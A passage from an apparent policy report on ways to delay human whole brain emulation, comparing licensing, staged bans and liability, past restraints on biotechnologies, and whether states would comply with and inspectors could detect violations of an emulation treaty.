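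A licensing threshold based only on machine size would also cover computers used for weather forecasting, drug discovery and commercial AI. As chips improved, an emulation would need fewer of them, and the threshold would have to fall until it covered ordinary businesses. It makes more sense to license the program, so that running a human-scale brain model requires permission on any hardware. Either kind of licence could be in force within a few years, but neither would delay any step before the first attempt to run a human brain emulation.

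Liability law could slow emulation by discouraging investors. A legislature could make whoever builds or runs an emulation pay for any harm it does, without proof of negligence, and could require insurance in advance. Investors would take this into account before an emulation existed, so the law could affect funding early. The effect would be strongest for a public company with a lot to lose, and weakest for a government laboratory or a startup with no assets. Harm to the emulation itself wouldn't count unless the law also let someone sue on its behalf. A badly drafted law could also cover companies that sell digital twins of brains to hospitals, and even a modest insurance bill might be enough to end a small product.

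### A total ban or a staged rule?

A ban on the whole field would apply to every step from the start. A staged rule would permit emulations of insects and fish, require review for those of mammals, and forbid running human-scale emulations.

| Project | Ban on the whole field | Staged rule |
|---|---|---|
| Emulating a fruit fly or larval zebrafish | Illegal | Allowed |
| Mapping the wiring of a mouse's hippocampus | Illegal if the ban includes mapping | Allowed |
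| Running a whole mouse brain to test an epilepsy drug | Illegal | Allowed after review |
| Using a digital twin to plan a patient's surgery | Illegal unless exempt | Allowed |
| Running a human-scale emulation | Illegal | Illegal |

Under a total ban, doctors and drug companies would have to rely on exemptions, and someone would have to decide when a model of diseased tissue becomes a step towards emulation. Under the staged rule, most medical research would never go before the regulator. The review for mammals could resemble the one for live animal experiments, and might add some months to a project that takes years. But a committee that took Metzinger's view of suffering might refuse nearly every project, which would turn the staged rule into a ban from the mouse stage onwards.

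The limit on human-scale runs should start well below the neuron count of a human brain. If it started at 90%, a company could build a model with 85%. A limit of 10%, or 8.6 billion neurons, would prevent this and still allow models up to about 120 times the size of a mouse brain. But a limit based on neuron count alone would have banned the Fudan simulation, which used guessed wiring and ran for only five minutes of brain time, at 1/120 of normal speed. The rule should therefore apply only to models whose wiring comes largely from scans at the level of single neurons, including models that run slowly.

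A total ban would delay emulation for longer than the staged rule if every capable country kept to it, because nobody would be learning how to build an emulation. The staged rule would allow nearly all of that learning. Zanichelli and colleagues expect working emulations of small animals to help justify the large investments needed for mammals, so allowing fly and fish emulations would probably speed up the move to mammals. If governments then lifted the last prohibition in 2045, a project could already have its methods, staff and mouse data ready, and might need only a few years to finish.

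Even so, the staged rule looks like the better policy for most governments. It restricts almost nothing besides the activity they want to prevent, so they are more likely to adopt it and less likely to repeal it under pressure from patients and hospitals. It also lets them find out whether emulation works in a fly before they put political effort into regulating human emulation. Its weakness is that it depends on a single prohibition at the end. Requiring a licence for human-scale scanning would add a second barrier several years earlier, with little disruption to medicine.

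### The levers compared

These ratings are judgements about how much each policy could change the chance of a human brain emulation before 2050, assuming the main scientific countries adopt it and keep to it.

| Lever | Step affected | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts to neuroscience budgets | Recordings and functional model | Moderate at best, and costly to medicine |
| No public money for human-scale work | Human scan and run | Weak now, moderate in the 2040s |
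| Consent and ethics approval | Donor brains, human recordings | Weak |
| Licence for human-scale scanning | Human scan | Strong |
| Equipment controls | Scanning | Moderate, and falling as light microscopes take over |
| Limits on connectome data | Functional model | Weak for human data, harmful for small animals |
| Licence for human-scale runs | Running the model | Strong, but only at the last step |
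| Liability | Private investment | Weak to moderate |
| Joint funding of animal data | Wiring, recordings and functional model | Moderate, in the direction of earlier arrival |

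## Have international restraints delayed other technologies?

International restraints have sometimes delayed other technologies, but the delays that can clearly be traced to them are short. In the 1970s biologists put off some genetic engineering experiments for one or two years. After almost thirty years of bans, nobody is known to have cloned a human being, but the bans may not be the reason, since cloning a person would be dangerous and few people want to do it. The Soviet Union broke the treaty against biological weapons on a huge scale, and a Chinese scientist produced gene-edited babies three years after leading researchers had asked everyone to wait.

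The hard part is working out when each technology would have arrived without the restraint. Suppose it would have been ready for use in year $S$, and that the restraint ends, or somebody breaks it, in year $R$. If the restraint forbids only the final use and leaves research alone, then

$$\text{delay} = \max(0,\ R - S)$$

A ban that ends before the technology is ready causes no delay, even if everyone obeyed it. $R$ is usually on record, but $S$ is a guess about what would have happened without the ban. If the ban also discourages research, the technology will be ready later than $S$, and the delay will be longer than the formula gives.

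### The recombinant DNA pause

Recombinant DNA is DNA that scientists have joined together from different organisms. In 1972, Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford combined DNA from a cancer-causing virus with DNA from a common gut bacterium. Berg planned to put the combined DNA back into the bacterium, but dropped the plan after another scientist raised concerns (Grace, *The Asilomar Conference*, 2015). In July 1974, a committee that Berg chaired asked scientists everywhere to stop some recombinant DNA experiments.

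The committee made its request in a published letter that had no legal force. The request covered experiments that gave bacteria self-copying DNA with genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined such DNA to animal viruses (Guttinger, 2017, *Trust in Science*). Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes the pause as "universally observed". The pause lasted until February 1975, when about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed, though not unanimously, to resume under strict safety rules. In June 1976 the NIH made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the years, and by 2015 they restricted very little.

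Restraint clearly caused this delay, because scientists already had the technique and were eager to use it. It delayed most of the blocked experiments by between seven months and two years, and some work with tumour viruses until about 1979. It hardly delayed the industry. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic method in November 1974, during the moratorium, and the biotechnology company Genentech opened in 1976.

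In 1978, a Harvard team racing to make human insulin in bacteria had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory in England because of the rules. Genentech and its partners built the insulin gene chemically, which the rules restricted much less, and succeeded first. The rules may have affected which team won more than they affected when human insulin was made.

Clear rules may even have helped the industry. Cambridge, Massachusetts, passed its own ordinances on recombinant DNA, and according to *A New Social Compact to Grapple with Mirror Life* (2025), the company Biogen chose to build its pilot plant there because the rules were consistent.

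Scientific support for the pause didn't last either. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later called the moratorium "a silly emotional response", according to the history of science magazine Distillations.

### Human reproductive cloning

Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in February 1997. Within weeks, President Clinton barred federal money for cloning people, and the Council of Europe opened its protocol against human cloning for signature the following January. Dozens of countries passed their own bans, although the United States never adopted a federal one.

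Almost every government opposed cloning babies, yet they failed to agree on a worldwide treaty. France and Germany proposed one in 2001 that would have covered only reproductive cloning. The United States, Costa Rica and others also wanted to ban cloning embryos for medical research, but Britain, China and several other countries refused to give up that research. In 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly voted 84 to 34, with 37 abstentions, for a non-binding declaration that called on states to prohibit all forms of human cloning incompatible with human dignity. Countries that wanted the embryo research continued it.

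Nobody is known to have broken the bans on cloning babies. Clonaid, a company linked to the Raëlian religious movement, announced a cloned baby in December 2002 but never produced evidence.

For the first two decades, difficulty alone probably explains why there were no human clones. Dolly was the only lamb from 277 attempts, and researchers didn't obtain stem cells from cloned human embryos until 2013. In 2018 a Chinese team announced the first monkeys cloned by the method that produced Dolly. Embryos made with cells from a fetus were implanted in 21 surrogate mothers and produced two healthy babies. Embryos made with cells from an adult were implanted in 42 surrogates and also produced two babies, but both soon died.

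If a similar effort with human surrogates could have succeeded by about 2020, restraint would account for some six years of delay so far, and the delay would still be growing. This probably overstates the effect of restraint, because demand is weak. Most people who can't conceive want a child, not a copy of themselves, and fertility clinics can usually offer them other options.

Credit for delaying human cloning can't be neatly divided between the danger and the bans, because danger delays a technology only if people are prevented from ignoring it. Scientists accepted the losses from cloning in monkeys, but they wouldn't accept them in women and babies, because medical ethics and the law forbid it.

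### Heritable genome editing

When scientists edit the DNA of an embryo, the resulting person can pass the change on to their children. CRISPR–Cas9, a cheap and fairly precise editing tool, made this practical in the early 2010s. In March and April 2015, groups of scientists called for a voluntary ban on using edited embryos, eggs or sperm to produce children. The ban was meant to be temporary, while researchers studied the risks.

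In November 2018 the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. The 2015 appeals had not led to a binding international moratorium, and China had no specific penalties for what he did, as Scientific American points out. He claimed to have followed guidance that leading American scientists and ethicists had published in 2017. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019.

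Calls for restraint then became firmer. In March 2019 scientists and bioethicists from seven countries called for a global moratorium, with support from the NIH and several national science academies (Yeager, *Scientists Push for a Moratorium on Human Germline Editing*). The proposal would have barred pregnancies but allowed laboratory research (The Hastings Center, *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing*). In May 2025 several scientific organisations, including the International Society for Cell and Gene Therapy, called for a ten-year moratorium (Center for Genetics and Society). Heritable editing is already illegal in 70 countries (Hunt 2026, *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies*).

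It is disputed whether the ten-year moratorium has held. Researchers have since edited human embryos in the laboratory. The newsletter *Human Possibilities* reports that the head of one of the societies that called for the moratorium said this work defied it, but that he took no further action. Three start-ups were considering embryo editing in 2025, according to Truthdig's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance*. One closed in March 2026 because its founders fell out, and one founder has already started another company.

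The 2015 appeals did not prevent the first birth, but they and the later bans may have stopped others from copying He. In 2019 the Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov announced plans to edit embryos to prevent inherited deafness, but Russia's health ministry called the idea premature, and he is not known to have gone ahead. Still, safety concerns are enough to explain most of the delay. CRISPR–Cas9 can cause large unintended changes in embryos, including the loss of a whole chromosome. Hunt describes two new studies that used base editing, which changes a single letter of DNA and is more precise. If that method becomes safe enough for clinics while the bans remain, it will be much easier to see what effect the bans have.

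Guttinger argues that a moratorium like this one can't end the way the 1974 pause did. In the 1970s, scientists could contain modified bacteria in secure laboratories and test whether they were dangerous. But a genetic change in an embryo might cause harm at any age, so a complete test would require letting edited people be born and grow up, which the moratorium forbids. Emulation raises the same problem if the worry is that emulations might suffer, because isolating the computer would protect people outside it but not the emulation. A moratorium on emulation "until we know it is safe" might therefore never meet its condition for ending.

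### Biological weapons

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in March 1975. It bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons, but it allows defensive research and has no inspectors. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) counts only two major non-nuclear arms agreements since the Second World War that require verification, and the convention is not one of them. Countries spent years negotiating an inspection protocol, but the talks collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the draft.

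The Soviet Union helped to negotiate the convention and violated it from the start. In the early 1970s it set up Biopreparat, a network of laboratories and factories that appeared to be civilian. Biopreparat and the programme's military sites employed tens of thousands of people. They turned smallpox, plague and anthrax into weapons and developed strains that resisted antibiotics. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The authorities blamed the deaths on infected meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after one of its directors, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed. South Africa, another party to the convention, ran a much smaller secret programme in the 1980s.

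The convention delayed the Soviet programme little, if at all, and may have made matters worse. Ken Alibek, a deputy director of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said he had believed the Americans had a secret programme too. Without inspections, neither side could prove that it had stopped.

*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) nevertheless lists biological weapons among the successes of arms control. The best argument for this is that very few countries have built them and no army has used them on a large scale since 1945. But President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, before the convention. Biological weapons act slowly, depend on the weather and can infect the army that uses them, and the United States had nuclear weapons anyway. Genetic engineering hasn't changed this as much as people feared. Grace cites David Baltimore, an organiser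 of Asilomar, who thinks natural organisms remain more promising as weapons than artificial ones.

The convention probably discouraged some smaller countries from pursuing these weapons by making them shameful and harder to build openly. There is no good estimate of how many years of delay this added.

### Mirror bacteria

Many biological molecules could exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed parts and its DNA from right-handed ones. A mirror bacterium would do the opposite. Immune systems and predators might fail to recognise it, and most medicines might not work against it, so it could cause fatal infections and spread through ecosystems with little to stop it.

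Nobody has made a mirror organism. In December 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned against trying, in the journal *Science* and a 299-page technical report. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* (October 2026) reports that several of them had considered mirror organisms a long-term goal but changed their minds after their own analysis. The only restraint so far is voluntary. The article calls for global rules, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and limits on work aimed at mirror life.

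In July 2026, the American research organisation RAND published a strategy for preventing the creation of mirror life. It recommends that the United States work with China and other scientific powers on collective restraint, and warns that working only with allies could provoke competition. Homeland Security Newswire's summary, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*, reports that some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026) reports that prevention is proving difficult, although almost everyone agrees that nobody should make mirror life.

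So far nobody has broken this restraint, and it has caused no measurable delay. The scientists who gave the warning in 2024 thought the capability was at least a decade away, and *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein 2026) gives a range of 10 to 30 years. If there are no mirror bacteria in 2040, it will be hard to tell whether restraint or technical difficulty was the reason. But restraint may already be pushing back when the technology would be ready, because some of the people best able to build a mirror cell have stopped trying.

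This restraint is easier to sustain because researchers give up little by accepting it. Mirror-image molecules could make longer-lasting drugs, but chemists can produce them without a living mirror cell. Issues in Science and Technology's *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* proposes a framework that would let some mirror research continue while preventing the harms that motivate a ban. However, the permitted work also produces components for a mirror cell. RAND expects few reliable warning signs before someone first builds one, and containment might be impossible by then.

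### What comparative studies find

Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas, argues that restraint looks rarer than it is because people remember dangerous weapons and failed treaties better than technologies that nobody built. Maas has collected about 160 possible cases of delay, restraint or abandonment, although he says many need much more analysis. The cases include radiological "death dust" weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 30 to 40 nuclear weapons programmes that countries started or considered.

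Maas's list may also exaggerate what restraint achieved. For example, he attributes the decline of early electric cars in America partly to buyers who saw petrol engines as more masculine, but poor batteries seem at least as good an explanation. He accepts that motives are often hard to establish, and that some governments gave up a technology because they thought it wouldn't work or would cost too much. Any list of unbuilt technologies will include many that nobody could have built profitably. Secret violations also make restraint look more successful than it was. In 1985 a historian would have counted the Biological Weapons Convention as a much greater success than it was.

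The research group AI Impacts tried to exclude unprofitable technologies by looking for "resisted technological temptations", cases where somebody could have expected to gain a lot but held back because of harm to others. Its paper *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares three such cases: geoengineering, nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. The paper finds that social norms can block technologies worth billions of dollars, especially when regulators enforce those norms. It also finds that limiting a technology's use slows its development. For instance, when countries built fewer nuclear plants, engineers had fewer chances to learn how to build them cheaply.

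The AI Impacts project selected only cases of successful restraint, so it can't show how often restraint succeeds. AI Impacts also doubts how tempting these technologies were, because much of the benefit would have gone to the public rather than to whoever built them. This is its main reason for caution, and it applies strongly to emulation, whose owner could keep most of the profits.

Geoengineering is perhaps the most relevant case for a field as small as emulation, because it shows that norms in a small field can be strong and yet one respected person can undo them quickly. Climate scientists treated research on cooling the planet as taboo until the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo. Within two years, the number of papers had risen more than twentyfold.

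Treaties have a worse record than Maas's list might suggest. Poirier and Hoffman's *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* summarises a systematic review of 224 quantitative studies of treaties between more than two countries. The review combined the results by policy area and found that only trade and finance treaties consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, the sea and security had no measurable effect overall. In those areas, enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion, was the only design choice linked to better results. Complaint procedures, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. Treaties negotiated by more countries also tended to achieve less.

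This evidence is broader than any set of case studies, but it doesn't transfer easily to a ban on emulation. Statisticians can measure whether child labour fell after a treaty, but they can't easily measure the effect of banning something that has never happened, because the count is zero either way. The finding about enforcement is more useful, since the cloning declaration, the 2015 appeals and the voluntary restraint on mirror bacteria all lack enforcement. He Jiankui went to prison under Chinese law, and no international agreement provided for punishing him.

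### Which case is closest to emulation?

The ratings in this table are judgements. The last row describes human emulation as it might look in the 2040s.

| Technology | Commercial value | Capable actors | Visibility | Overlap with medicine | Moral revulsion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA in 1974 | High | Dozens of laboratories | Low | High | Moderate |
| Human cloning | Low | Many fertility clinics, in principle | Low until a birth | High for embryo research | Very strong |
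| Heritable editing | Moderate, perhaps high | Many clinics and laboratories | Low until a birth | High | Strong, but weaker for preventing disease |
| Biological weapons | Almost none, with doubtful military value | Dozens of countries | Low | High | Very strong |
| Mirror bacteria | Low | Few, so far | Low | Moderate, through mirror molecules | Mostly fear |
| Human emulation | Potentially very high | A few governments and large companies | High for scanning, lower for running | High for partial models | Uncertain |

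Human cloning is the closest precedent for brain emulation. Both technologies would copy a person in some sense, which many people find disturbing regardless of safety. Both have animal versions that can develop legally while the human version is forbidden. Companies sell cloned dogs and horses, and a staged rule on emulation would similarly permit fly and fish models. In UN negotiations, almost every country opposed cloning babies, but they lost the chance of a binding treaty because some insisted that the ban also cover cloning for medical research. A treaty against all brain modelling could easily fail in the same way.

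Emulation should be easier to restrain than cloning in one respect, because scanning a human brain would take an industrial-scale project, while a fertility clinic could attempt cloning discreetly. Running the finished model would be harder to notice than scanning, since the data centre would look much like any other from the outside.

Human cloning differs from emulation in commercial value. A cloned baby has full human rights and takes about twenty years to grow up, so nobody can make much money from one. An emulation could start work on its first day, and its owner could copy it. Norms against cloning have had to restrain a few eccentric doctors and a religious sect, while those against emulation might have to restrain some of the world's richest companies, or a government that expected a strategic advantage, as the Soviet Union did.

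Maas thinks restraint has been easier when a technology takes a long time to build, its payoff is uncertain, and nothing useful can be sold before it is finished. Emulation would take a long time to build and its payoff is uncertain, but sales of medical models and brain-mapping tools could fund some of the work. Restraint will probably be easiest in the 2030s, while a human emulation is still expensive and speculative. It will become harder once there is a working mouse emulation, because investors will then have a reason to believe a human one is possible.

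If emulation would otherwise arrive in 2048, a pause as short as the one in the 1970s could delay it past 2050, provided the pause came at the very end of the work. If it would otherwise arrive in 2040, the restraint would have to hold for ten years against people who already knew how to build an emulation. None of the five cases clearly shows a ban doing that.

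## Would the main countries comply, and could violations be detected?

Most governments would give up almost nothing by complying with a ban on human-scale emulation today, because none is known to be building one. They would have more reason to cheat once a mouse emulation worked, and by the 2040s they might be able to hide most of the work.

### Who could build an emulation?

The United States is probably best placed to try, since it has a large brain-mapping programme and many of the relevant companies. NIH's May 2026 call for applications, *BRAIN Initiative Connectivity across Scales (BRAIN CONNECTS)*, gives treating and curing brain disorders as the ultimate goal and still requires only regional maps of the human brain.

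NIH staff are substantially involved in these projects, and grant holders must join a network with common methods and data tools. The American government would therefore probably know if a grant holder started work on a human emulation, but it knows less about companies that take no grants. NIH has also stopped paying foreign subcontractors through ordinary grants. Researchers can still collaborate abroad without NIH money, but they will have fewer reasons to visit each other's laboratories, and those visits are a cheap way to learn what another country is doing.

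China's national brain programme aims to understand cognition, treat brain disorders and develop brain-inspired AI. In 2021 the government allocated more than 3.1 billion yuan (about $480 million) to it. Recent work is mostly practical. Yicai (2026), a Chinese financial news outlet, reported the launch of three projects at Beijing's main brain institute, all on brain-computer interfaces.

*China's Advanced AI Research*, published in 2022 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, is the best outside survey of Chinese laboratories. It lists ten institutions under the heading of brain-inspired AI, connectomics and whole brain emulation. One of them, a centre of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, coordinates 39 research institutions and studies whole-brain wiring. In 2018 it set up a park in Shanghai with a budget of $1.5 billion for brain-inspired AI. None of the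 ten entries describes a plan to emulate a human brain.

Japan's stated aim sounds closest to emulation. Its six-year programme, Brain/MINDS 2.0, aims to "digitally reconstruct brain structure and function", according to the International Brain Initiative's *A conversation with Brain/MINDS 2.0 on advancing global neuroscience collaboration*. The research institute RIKEN and seven partners lead the work, and this "digital brain" is central to it, according to OIST's *Digital Brain Project*. But the data the programme's leaders offer to share are MRI scans, marmoset brain data and gene expression maps, which cannot substitute for a human connectome. Brain/MINDS describes the digital brain as a way to find treatments for dementia and other disorders. Japan's science ministry, MEXT (2025), expects dementia to cost the country about 21 trillion yen in 2030, though it also hopes brain research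 will advance AI.

Europe's Human Brain Project began with the most ambitious goal of all, but it ended in 2023.

The people who say they want human emulation are mostly outside government. The Carboncopies Foundation, a small American non-profit, exists to promote it, and the startup Eon Systems hopes to emulate flies and mice first, then people. A Chinese gaming billionaire and his wife founded the Tianqiao and Chrissy Chen Institute at Caltech, which CSET reports has a long-term interest in "cognitive uploads aimed at immortality". None of these could pay for a human emulation at present prices. Google could, but it hasn't announced a plan to make one.

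The main governments could sign a narrow treaty without giving up any work they have told their researchers to do. A broad treaty would be harder to agree on, because China's plan for 2026–30 names brain-computer interfaces as a future industry, according to Business Standard's *Beyond AI*, and Japan would be unlikely to accept limits on digital models for dementia research.

### Why restraint gets more expensive

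At today's prices, even a successful emulation would be a poor investment. If it needed 20,000 graphics processors at $2 an hour each, running it in real time would cost $40,000 an hour, compared with about $200 for a senior professional. The price of computing would have to fall 200-fold to match that, so any large profits would come from later emulations, not the first. By then, other AI might do the same work for less.

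But governments might also want a strategic lead, or fear that a rival will get one. CSET notes that China's 2017 AI plan seeks a "first mover advantage", and lists the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science among the institutions that work with the Beijing brain institute. The army would therefore probably hear about a breakthrough early, though this is not evidence of a military emulation project. CSET also thinks China is no more likely than half a dozen other states to use advanced AI to harm the United States, and warns against repeating the "missile gap" of the 1950s, when Americans armed themselves against a Soviet lead that didn't exist. A mistaken belief that a rival has an emulation project could start a race as easily as a correct one.

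Medicine gives governments much less reason to cheat, provided the treaty permits partial models and animal emulations.

### A two-country example

Suppose that two countries, A and B, must each decide whether to build a human emulation. A project costs $C$ and has a probability $p$ of success. The first country to succeed gains $V$, and the other loses $L$ because it has fallen behind. If both build, assume that the overall chance of success is still $p$ and that each is equally likely to be first. Each country's expected payoff is then:

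- $0$ if both hold back;
- $pV - C$ if it builds alone;
- $-pL$ if it holds back while the other builds;
- $\frac{p}{2}(V - L) - C$ if both build.

Let $C$ be $30 billion, $V$ $200 billion and $L$ $100 billion. The cost is in line with Schons's "tens of billions", but the other two figures are invented. The table gives the results in billions of dollars.

| Chance of success | Both hold back | Only A builds | Both build |
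|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −20, B: −5 | A: −27.5, B: −27.5 |
| 50% | A: 0, B: 0 | A: +70, B: −50 | A: −5, B: −5 |

At 5%, A does better by holding back whatever B does. Even if A were certain that B was cheating, A would lose 5 by holding back and 27.5 by building too. A treaty would hold without inspectors, but it would achieve very little because neither country wanted to build anyway.

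At 50%, A does better by building whether or not B builds, and the same is true for B. So both build and each loses 5, although neither would have lost anything if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two parties who each act sensibly end up worse off than if they had cooperated.

Building alone becomes profitable once $pV$ exceeds $C$, which happens at a 15% chance of success. Above 20%, building is profitable even if the rival builds too. Between 15% and 20%, it is profitable only if the rival doesn't build, so the outcome depends on which country commits first. One convincing mouse emulation might raise the expected chance of success from 5% to well over 20% within a year, faster than diplomats usually negotiate a treaty. If the cost of building fell to $10 billion, the thresholds would drop to 5% and about 7%.

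The example leaves out the harms that might justify a ban, such as mass suffering or a permanent dictatorship. Counting them would make restraint more attractive, but only to a government that took them seriously. A country that expected to win might assume it would use emulation responsibly.

Inspections change the calculation. Suppose B has a probability $d$ of discovering A's secret project in time to stop it, and then imposes a penalty $F$. A's payoff from cheating is

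$$(1-d)\,pV - C - dF$$

If A's hidden project has a 50% chance of success and there is no penalty for being caught, B must catch A more than 70% of the time to make cheating unprofitable. A $50 billion penalty lowers the required detection rate to about 47%. A treaty's survival into the 2040s therefore depends heavily on whether inspectors could find a hidden project about half the time.

### What inspectors could see

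The functional model would be the hardest part to police. To learn the rules by which neurons change over time, researchers could grow human neurons in dishes, stimulate them and measure the result. A million such measurements might cost about $100 million and take 60 microscopes a year. From the outside, this work would look like drug screening, and much of it might actually be drug screening. Once known, the rules could be written as equations and software that fit on a laptop. Inspectors could also do little to stop a theorist from working out the rules from published research.

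Animal emulations would be easy to detect, but a staged rule would allow them, and a cheating country would learn from them most of what it needed to know to emulate a human brain.

A fast scan of a human brain is the best thing to look for. With expansion microscopy, scanning one brain in a year would take very roughly 16,000 microscopes and 1,500 technicians, even assuming that engineers can combine today's fastest optics with today's best tissue preparation. Manufacturers currently make only a few hundred suitable research microscopes a year. A government could build its own from lasers, cameras and moving stages, but suppliers would notice orders on that scale. The site would also need a very large tissue laboratory and storage for around a thousand exabytes (a billion terabytes) of raw images, or perhaps ten exabytes after compression. Inspectors allowed to visit would be able to tell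 it from an ordinary neuroscience department within a day.

Inspectors would still have to be careful about what they counted as a violation. A laboratory making the regional maps that NIH wants could legally slice and image whole human brains. Legal and illegal scans would differ in resolution, so inspectors would need to examine the images or the microscopes' settings, not just count the brains.

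The finished model would need only a tiny share of the world's computing power. If the world has the equivalent of 100 million high-end AI processors by the end of 2027, as some forecasts suggest, the 20,000 needed for the model would be one in 5,000. Inspectors couldn't use satellite photographs or electricity bills to tell an emulation from an AI company's other work.

Logs from inside the data centre might reveal a brain emulation. A detailed brain model has to update its neurons about every tenth of a millisecond, and all the processors must exchange signals before the next step. The model also makes little use of the matrix-multiplication circuits that AI systems rely on. An inspector with access to the logs could probably tell that the machine wasn't training a language model, although the operator might claim that it was simulating the weather. The inspector would have to see the program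 itself to be sure, and neither a company nor an army would show it willingly.

### A slow scan in forty laboratories

A country that wanted to avoid attention could divide the brain among existing laboratories and take longer, rather than build a site with 16,000 microscopes. The table uses the same rough estimates and assumes that the total amount of work doesn't change.

| Project | Duration | Microscopes in total | Microscopes per laboratory | Technicians per laboratory |
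|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site | 1 year | 16,000 | 16,000 | 1,500 |
| Forty laboratories | 10 years | 1,600 | 40 | about 4 |
| Forty laboratories, microscopes ten times faster | 10 years | 160 | 4 | about 4 |

Violations would become harder to detect as the technology improves. Forty microscopes in one laboratory would look unusual today, but a tenfold improvement would reduce the number needed to four, which would not stand out. That improvement is plausible by the 2040s, given how quickly the cost of mapping small brains has fallen. Zanichelli and colleagues put the cost per neuron at about $16,500 for the original worm connectome and $100 for recent fish projects. The final run would also become easier to hide, because processors with ten times the memory would reduce a 20,000-processor cluster to about 2,000.

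Dividing the work among institutions wouldn't look suspicious either, because large neuroscience projects already do this for good reasons. In its 2026 call for projects, the National Natural Science Foundation of China (2026) allows up to eight institutions to share most projects and up to ten to share some. NIH also wants its mapping projects to work as one network.

A secret slow scan would still have weaknesses. Neurons run across the boundaries between blocks of tissue, so a central team would have to fit about 1.2 million pieces together, and that team would know what the project was. Scanning also destroys the brain, so if the researchers discovered in the eighth year that they had failed to record an essential protein, they would have to start again with another brain, whereas a one-year project would find the same mistake seven years earlier.

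The most important weakness is that the argument depends on when the methods are ready. If they are ready in 2038, a one-year scan would leave more than a decade to build and test the model before 2050, while a ten-year scan would finish in 2048 and leave less than two years. Inspectors who could detect only large, fast projects would still be useful, because cheats would have to work slowly and would probably miss 2050. That advantage disappears if the methods are ready by the early 2030s, or if faster microscopes let forty ordinary laboratories finish in two or three years.

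As a rough judgement, inspectors with good access might have an 80% chance of catching a one-year scan at a single site, and perhaps a 20 to 40% chance of catching a slow one. In the two-country example, an 80% chance is enough to deter cheating without a penalty, but a 20 to 40% chance isn't enough even with the $50 billion penalty.

### Would anyone let the inspectors in?

All of this assumes that inspectors can visit laboratories and data centres. CSET saw "little chance" that China would allow direct safety inspections of its AI infrastructure. The United States might also refuse them, since it rejected the draft inspection protocol for biological weapons in 2001, and American companies would worry about trade secrets. Inspections limited to brain-scanning laboratories would be easier to accept, because they hold fewer secrets than AI data centres.

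Without access, governments would have to rely on public information. CSET's *China AI Brain Research* (2020) proposed a team of American specialists to monitor Chinese work from open sources, on the principle of "trust, but verify". Two years later, CSET was trying to build a database for this purpose. But in its summary of another study, *China's Cognitive AI Research*, CSET says that the United States and its allies still can't gather detailed enough information. It also argues that agreements based on trust are "sterile" without open access to scientific literature.

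Neuroscience is currently well suited to this kind of monitoring. The field is small, and many of its researchers publish, share data and meet. Digital Brain Project's *JNS 2025 Symposia* lists brain modellers from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the Allen Institute and Japan's RIKEN in the same session. If ten of a country's leading connectomics researchers stopped publishing at once, their colleagues would notice. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American papers on nuclear fission had stopped appearing, and guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb.

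Budgets are a poorer guide to violations. The Washington Times (2025) reported that China's spending on alternative routes to AGI, including brain-inspired ones, is difficult to determine. A country could spread the cost of a slow scan, a few billion dollars over ten years, across ordinary grants for dementia research.

People inside a project might be the most useful source of evidence about violations. The West learned the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme from a defector, not from satellites. A treaty could offer rewards and asylum to scientists who report violations, which would cost little and could expose projects that inspectors never visit. This offer would work better against a single large site than against a project split among forty laboratories, where most technicians would not know they were handling part of a human emulation.

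### Sanctions and shared benefits

Penalties would work reasonably well against small countries and companies. A company could move to a state outside the treaty, but it would have to import its microscopes and processors, and the exporting countries could refuse to sell. If a company stayed at home, its government could take away its licence or prosecute its directors.

Nobody could impose a comparable penalty on the United States or China. Each could restrict trade with the other, at great cost to itself, but they have already imposed some of those restrictions in their disputes over chips, which leaves them less to threaten. The more credible penalty is that if one resumes work, the other will too. This deters a country that expects a close race, but not one that thinks it has a ten-year lead. Relying on this penalty also means that a false accusation could end the treaty.

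Members could instead give each other benefits that a country would lose if caught cheating. If those benefits were worth $50 billion to each country, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating in the example would fall from 47% to 35%, which is within the range for a slow scan. Losing the benefits would work like an extra penalty, so this approach also depends on detecting violations, but governments agree on rewards more easily than on punishments.

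Medical benefits would be a safer reward for treaty members than brain data. The leaders of Japan's programme told the International Brain Initiative that neuroscience needs "borderless" collaboration, because no country alone can collect enough data from people and animals. Access to shared data would therefore be attractive, but a member that left the treaty would keep everything it had already downloaded, and detailed wiring data would help it build the emulation that the treaty forbids. Members could instead share drug trial results, tools for planning brain surgery and early access to new treatments, all of which need renewing every year. Japan would have a strong reason to stay in for these because of the costs it expects from dementia. They would matter much less to a government that wanted emulation for military reasons.

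## How would limits on advanced AI change the date?

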